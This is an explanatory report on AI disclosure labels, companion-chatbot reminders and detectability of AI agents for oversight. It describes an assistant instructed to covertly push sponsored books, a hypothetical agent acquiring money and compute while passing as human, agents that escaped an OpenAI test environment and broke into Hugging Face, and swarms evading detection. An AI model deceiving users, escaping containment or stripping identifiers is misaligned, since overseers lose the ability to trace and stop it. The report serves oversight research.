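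Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But a reader who calls an argument unpersuasive may still have moved towards its conclusion, so the experiments that measure opinions before and after reading are more informative.

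It isn't obvious that labeling a text as AI-generated should change readers' opinions of it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels reduced trust in news headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed that an AI had written the whole text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found that a representative sample of British people rated an article as less accurate when it carried the label. If the article is accurate, readers learn something about its author from the label but end up slightly worse informed about its subject.

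A label can be useful even if it doesn't change people's opinions, because some may simply want to know whether they are arguing with a neighbour or a machine. The experiments undermine the claim that a label alone protects people from manipulation, but not the claim that people have a right to know, which doesn't depend on whether the information changes their minds.

### Hidden selling and fraud

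*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to testing whether notices protect people from fraud. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers used either a search page or an AI shopping assistant to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". In some groups, they instructed the assistant to push those books.

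| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the assistant's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant pushed them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant pushed them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant pushed them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

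The warning and labels doubled people's accuracy in spotting the promoted books, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and offered people a dollar in place of their book, the share who kept the book dropped by about five points in all three groups the assistant had pushed. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, so some of them seem not to have taken in the labels.

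These labels disclosed a commercial motive but had much less effect than the quoted instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The tasks were very different, but the amount of detail may also have mattered. Shoppers are used to scrolling past the word "Sponsored", while few people have read a bot's instructions to conceal its purpose.

Nobody in the book experiment lost money to a lie, so it can't show how a notice would affect a real scam. A notice might help more in a scam, if the scammer gave one, because a pensioner who hears that the "retired nurse" on the phone is an AI knows that the nurse is invented.

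### Companions and reminders

Most users of companion chatbots know they are talking to an AI, and many become attached anyway. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" to describe how people know that the chatbot can't care about them but still feel connected to it. One user of the companion app Replika wrote that she knew it was an app, but "she does genuinely make me happy".

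New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and California has a similar rule for minors. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may be useless or harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they reason that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it is software and won't judge them or gossip about them at school, whereas the laws assume that people get attached because they forget this. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the bond it is supposed to weaken.

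The main worry about reminding people that a chatbot isn't a person is the effect on those who are isolated. If a chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel supported, a reminder may make them feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, quotes Campos-Castillo calling for research on how to word and time reminders before lawmakers rely on them.

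There is some evidence for the sadness that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. But this person already knew they were talking to an AI, and might have felt the same with or without a reminder. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base their predictions about reminders on research into attachment and self-disclosure, and have not tested the reminders.

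The case for reminders starts with users who don't know they are talking to an AI. Researchers at the University of British Columbia studied 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to chatbots. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the first author, Karen Shen, says that chatbots are so convincing that some users don't realise they aren't real. Her team thinks reminders within the chat could help. People who post about addiction to chatbots aren't typical users, but they are among those the laws are meant to protect.

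Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, agree that saying "I am not human" is not enough. They want companions to explain that they have no consciousness and cannot return a user's feelings, and suggest giving reminders during emotional or intimate conversations instead of at set intervals. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt a lonely user during those conversations. Both views are plausible, and only a trial can show which is right.

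A randomised trial of repeated reminders that a chatbot is an AI is feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people that varied the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on another four-week experiment, with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Researchers could vary the reminders in the same way and measure loneliness, attachment and time spent chatting, with support on hand for anyone in distress. Until they do, a clear notice at the start is easier to defend than repeated interruptions, at least for adults who have sought out a companion and know what it is.

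### Label fatigue

People may stop noticing a label they see all the time, an effect called label fatigue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their disclosure of a bot's instructions could lose its effect as people get used to it. In their experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it, but that was after just one short conversation. Among people who saw no label, 29.5% also reported seeing one. They may have been guessing, or AI labels may already be so familiar that people assume one was there.

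A host who gets one AI call a week will probably listen to the announcement. If she gets thirty a day, she may stop paying attention to it, as many airline passengers do with the safety briefing. That would weaken a notice meant to put her on her guard, but it would also reduce the lost bookings that operators worry about. Her right to know would be less affected, since she could still listen whenever she wanted to. Single-session experiments can't measure these effects. Researchers would have to give the same people notices for months and check from time to time whether they still paid attention.

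### What people infer from a missing label

Labels also affect how people judge things that aren't labelled. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed this with warnings on false news headlines. In two online experiments, a total of 6,739 Americans saw a mix of true and false headlines laid out as on Facebook, according to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. People believed false headlines less when they carried warnings. But people who saw warnings on some false headlines believed the unmarked false ones more than people who saw no warnings at all, apparently because they took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

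According to 1cademy's *The implied truth effect*, unmarked false headlines in the first experiment gained almost a third as much belief as marked ones lost. The effect of warnings therefore depends on how many false headlines get marked. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false headline by 3 points and raises belief in each unmarked one by 1 point. If fact-checkers mark 50 of 100 false headlines, they remove 150 points of false belief and add 50. If they can mark only 20, they remove 60 and add 80, so false belief increases overall. The real increase per unmarked headline would probably shrink as warnings became rarer, because people would read less into their absence. Adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the added belief in unmarked false headlines.

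AI labels can have the same side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with those images. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled ones. People had taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, when it only showed where the image came from.

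A disclosure law for phone agents encourages a similar mistake, which both human swindlers and AI agents that don't identify themselves could exploit. A host who correctly assumes that a caller is human because the caller hasn't disclosed being an AI may wrongly conclude that the caller is also honest. A personhood credential would be the equivalent of a "Verified" tag.

People without an AI label don't always gain trust, either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers who know that some of what they see comes from AI start to distrust writing they suspect of being AI-generated. A missing label may therefore reassure readers that a writer is human only to the extent that they think people comply with labelling rules.

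## Whether detectability helps oversight of agents

Overseeing agents requires noticing that an agent is present, tracing it to its provider and principal, halting it if it does harm, and measuring how many agents are doing what. Measurement is needed because some harms show up only in totals. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that a company uses to screen, interview and hire staff. Bias in its decisions could be hard to spot in one company and become clear only across many.

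### What each signal can do

A recognisably artificial manner helps people notice an agent, but not trace it, stop it or tell how many agents there are. Suppose a fault makes a booking agent phone the same fifty restaurants every few minutes. A host who hears a metallic voice can hang up, but the voice won't help her trace the agent, prevent the next call or tell whether one agent or a hundred are calling.

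| Job | Disclosure | Machine-readable mark | Behavioural tell | Agent identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the agent | Enough for the person who hears or reads it | Enough if somebody runs the detector | Sometimes enough | Enough for whoever checks it |
| Trace it | Only if it names the principal truthfully | Usually leads to the provider at most | Suggests a product at most | Leads to the provider, and to the principal if the two are linked |
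| Halt it | Lets one person end one contact | Lets a platform remove one post | Lets a site block one session | Lets a site block the agent and ask its provider to stop it |
| Measure agents | Only if somebody keeps a record | Counts marked content | Gives a rough estimate | Counts agents that carry one |

Identifiers help oversight the most, but they depend on other people acting. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams. She could match the identifier on its transactions to a record of who deployed it, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut it down. If the deployer ignores her, the scams continue, though she knows from the identifier whom to penalise.

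Stopping an agent can also mean stopping others it has started. Chan and colleagues warn that there is no reliable way to tell when an agent has created a sub-agent. They suggest that deployers monitor agents as they work and pause unusual actions until the user approves them, much as banks suspend a card after a suspicious payment. This is quicker than waiting for a regulator. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that authorities that check only intermittently lack suitable tools to intervene in agents' actions.

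Tracing an agent to its principal doesn't settle who is to blame. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, distinguishes actions the user ordered from those the agent inferred from a vague instruction and those it started by itself. Investigators need the agent's records to tell these apart, but some actions can't be classified with certainty, and even complete records may allow more than one explanation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, points out that developers can at least build agents to record their own activity automatically, which isn't possible with human employees.

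To measure agent activity, somebody has to collect the signals from many places. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable and that outside researchers can analyse. Researchers would often need only totals, such as the number of agents making payments each month, so they wouldn't have to learn whose agents they were.

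### The safety argument

Chan and colleagues worry that agents can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. Detectability could help the people an agent deals with along the way provide some oversight.

An agent pursuing a goal its developer never intended might try to get more money and computing power by hiring a freelancer, opening an account with a cloud company and gathering supporters on a forum. The freelancer has no reason to ask who owns the agent if it passes as a small business owner, but if he knows that his client is an AI, he can ask, and he may refuse the job or report the agent.

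Disclosure would tell each of these people that they were dealing with an AI agent, and an identifier could link their separate dealings with it. Linking them matters because each step might look harmless on its own. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for agents that gain significant influence, for instance by making large transactions, using a lot of computing power or running many sub-agents.

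The safety argument for detectability is weakest for the agents that worry people most, those acting against their developers' wishes. Such an agent has as much reason as a criminal to remove any identifying signal it controls, and a single instruction is usually enough to stop today's models from disclosing that they are AI.

The argument that detectability helps oversight is stronger for accidents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The company can see the traffic but not the account behind it. The agent's owner has nothing to hide and would probably want to know about the problem, so an identifier with a contact address could end it quickly.

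### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how separate the four jobs can be. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion, but that the company did not know which model powered it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and they had escaped the test environment.

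OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An internal alert drew OpenAI's attention to unexpected behaviour in a test |
| 20 | The companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI began containment |
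| 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the experimental models involved |
| 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one more version |

Hugging Face noticed the agents without any disclosure or mark, and stopped them on its own systems before it knew whose they were. But it could not trace them until a week after the intrusion ended, when two separate investigations happened to overlap. On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking about the intrusion as a possible victim.

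A rule that agents must seem artificial would not have helped here, because the agents broke in through software and didn't need to pass as people. An identifier might have saved days, but OpenAI never meant these agents to reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them a public one. Agents that got past the controls on their network might also have got past whatever attached the identifier.

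Knowing whose agents they are doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop them, either. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to unexpected agent activity in an earlier run of the same test. The staff knew the agents were OpenAI's, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Hugging Face met another obstacle that had little to do with detectability. It tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack material. It instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, and says the work took hours rather than the usual days.

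### Controls that the agent cannot remove

If a hostile agent will drop its own signals, oversight has to rely on something outside the agent. Chan and colleagues first consider the services that agents need. A bank that refuses agents without a trusted identifier would also have to check its human customers before high-risk transactions, because an agent could pose as a human. Forged or stolen documents would defeat some of those checks. This approach protects a bank fairly well, since banks check identities anyway, but it would work poorly for a forum whose members want to stay anonymous.

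Companies that rent out computing power can also notice when a customer is running agents on a very large scale and ask what safeguards are in place. They would miss a few agents running on someone's own hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of companies dominate the market, watching their customers would come close to watching much of society.

In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues suggest that online services give agents a separate channel from the one people use. In an emergency, a service could close the agent channel and leave people's access open, which could halt thousands of agents at once without tracing any of them. Closing the channel would not stop agents that use the ordinary website. Agents may choose the separate channel if it is faster and more reliable, but that advantage shrinks as they get better at using websites built for people, so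 Chan and colleagues think the time to introduce such channels may be short.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. It relies on most capable agents running on a model hosted by a company, the "vendor". The victim of an attack sees what the agent does, and the vendor has logs linking each use of the model to an account, but neither can connect the agent's actions to the logs.

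1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, in something the agent is about to read. It could be an unusual reference code in a reply to the agent's message.
3. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the code ends up in the vendor's logs.
4. The authorised body gives the vendor the code and a narrow range of times. The vendor searches its logs and finds the account.

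In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, codes of this kind identified the right session almost every time. A hostile operator can keep an exact code out of the logs. For those cases, Chocron and colleagues use features that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job. They report that this version held up against attempts to evade it.

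Even hostile operators often depend on vendors. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. They also cite a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. In both cases the operators used the models through accounts with the vendors, although such accounts can be held under false names.

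The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model themselves, and it requires logs. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud companies offered business customers terms under which the companies kept no logs of model use or, in Google's case, deleted them after 72 hours. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 72 hours, its records of the intrusion would have been gone by the day Hugging Face announced it. Customers have good reasons to want such terms, including protecting trade secrets and complying with privacy law, and a duty to keep logs longer would make both harder.

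Canaries might still have shortened the search in July, because Hugging Face could have asked the main vendors to look for a code planted on its systems. That would have worked only if OpenAI had searched the records of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

Outside controls therefore answer the objection when an agent needs something from a cooperating company, such as a bank account or a hosted model. They do little about someone who runs an open-weight model at home and only wants to post on a forum.

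### Forty unmarked agents

Suppose 1,000 accounts are arguing about a new bypass on a town's forum, and 400 of them are agents. The law requires agents' accounts to carry a visible mark, and 90% of the agents comply. The forum now has 360 marked accounts. The other 640 belong to 600 people and 40 agents, so the share of agents among accounts that look human has fallen from 40% to about 6%. In general,

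*share of unmarked accounts that are agents = a(1 − m) / (1 − am)*

where *a* is the share of all accounts that are agents and *m* is the share of agents that carry a mark. If only half the agents comply, the result is 25%. If 99% do, it is below 1%.

Marking 360 of 400 agents would greatly help someone who wants to know whether she is arguing with a neighbour, but it may improve safety only a little. If each marked agent posts one false claim a month and each unmarked agent posts fifty, the forty unmarked agents post 2,000 of the 2,360 false claims, or 85%. Readers may also trust those forty more than before, just as people in experiments believed false headlines without warnings more when other headlines carried them.

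Before the law, a moderator looking for the 40 accounts would have had to check about 25 of the 1,000 to find one. Now she can leave out the marked accounts and check about 16. The improvement is small because most of the accounts she still has to search belong to people.

The marks also let the moderator count 360 agents, but that is only a minimum, since some agents may be unmarked. To estimate how many, she could investigate a random sample of the unmarked accounts. If she found 10 agents among 160, her best estimate would be 40 unmarked agents in total, though anything from about 20 to 70 would be plausible. She would need better evidence than the posts themselves, because people are so bad at recognising AI writing.

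### AI swarms

The forty agents are more dangerous if they work together. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared aims, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The researchers fear that swarms will fabricate consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they could mistake forty accounts with different ages, jobs and writing styles for forty neighbours.

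Much of this is still a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections. Earlier campaigns relied on human labour and often reached few people. In the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove some of the cost and speed constraints that held such campaigns back.

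Swarms also weaken one of the main behavioural signs used for detection. Platforms usually find coordinated accounts because they behave too much alike, for example by posting the same text at the same time. Agents that vary their wording and posting times are harder to find this way. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to search continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits, but they expect an arms race and aim only to make manipulation more expensive. Real campaigners also post in bursts when something angers them, so a detector may mistake a popular protest for a swarm.

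Marking every agent's account as AI would not reveal a swarm. Readers would see forty AI accounts in favour of the bypass, but not whether forty residents had each sent an agent or one construction company had sent them all. An identifier linked to the principal could show which was the case. It wouldn't have to name the company publicly, since a shared pseudonym would be enough to show that all forty accounts have the same principal.

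The same information would be useful about people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes influence operations in several African countries that combine fake accounts with paid influencers, political consultancies, sham news outlets and locally recruited operators. A duty to mark agents would not cover the people in these operations. The paper also distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from campaigns that people run with the help of generative AI. A count of AI-marked posts would not separate these three, and it would include posts by residents who used AI to correct their grammar.

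Schroeder and colleagues call certifying that users are human "no panacea", partly because swarms could take over verified accounts. They prefer a mix of measures, including verified but anonymous posting, an end to advertising revenue from swarm content, and audited figures on how much of each platform's traffic comes from bots. The audits matter because fake accounts inflate the engagement that platforms sell to advertisers, which gives platforms a reason not to search thoroughly for them.

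### Comparing identified and unidentified agents

Nobody has yet shown that identified agents are quicker to trace and stop. Incident records could test this if they included the dates when the harm began, when someone noticed it, when investigators reached the provider and the principal, and when the agent stopped. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the record would show that investigators reached the provider about nine days after the intrusion began, and that OpenAI had shut down the last version after 18 days. Each record should also include which signals the agent carried and whether its model was hosted by a vendor. The international "AI Influence Observatory" that Schroeder and colleagues propose could collect such records for influence campaigns.

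Simply comparing how long incidents last with and without identifiers would overstate the benefit of identifiers. Operators who identify their agents tend to be honest and easy to reach, so their incidents would end sooner even if the identifiers had no effect. Comparing accidents at similar companies, some of which use identifiers, would be fairer. The data would still omit incidents that nobody notices, which probably involve unidentified agents more often.

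Drills would avoid both problems. Testers could release agents on websites whose owners had agreed to it, and have them misbehave in an obvious but harmless way, such as sending far too many requests. They would randomly give half the agents identifiers and time how long the sites took to notice each agent, reach the testers and get it stopped. In a second round, a hostile team could run the agents and drop or forge any signal. If identifiers saved days in the first round but no time in the second, lawmakers would have good grounds to require them to help deal with accidents, but would need controls outside the agent to deal with deliberate misuse.
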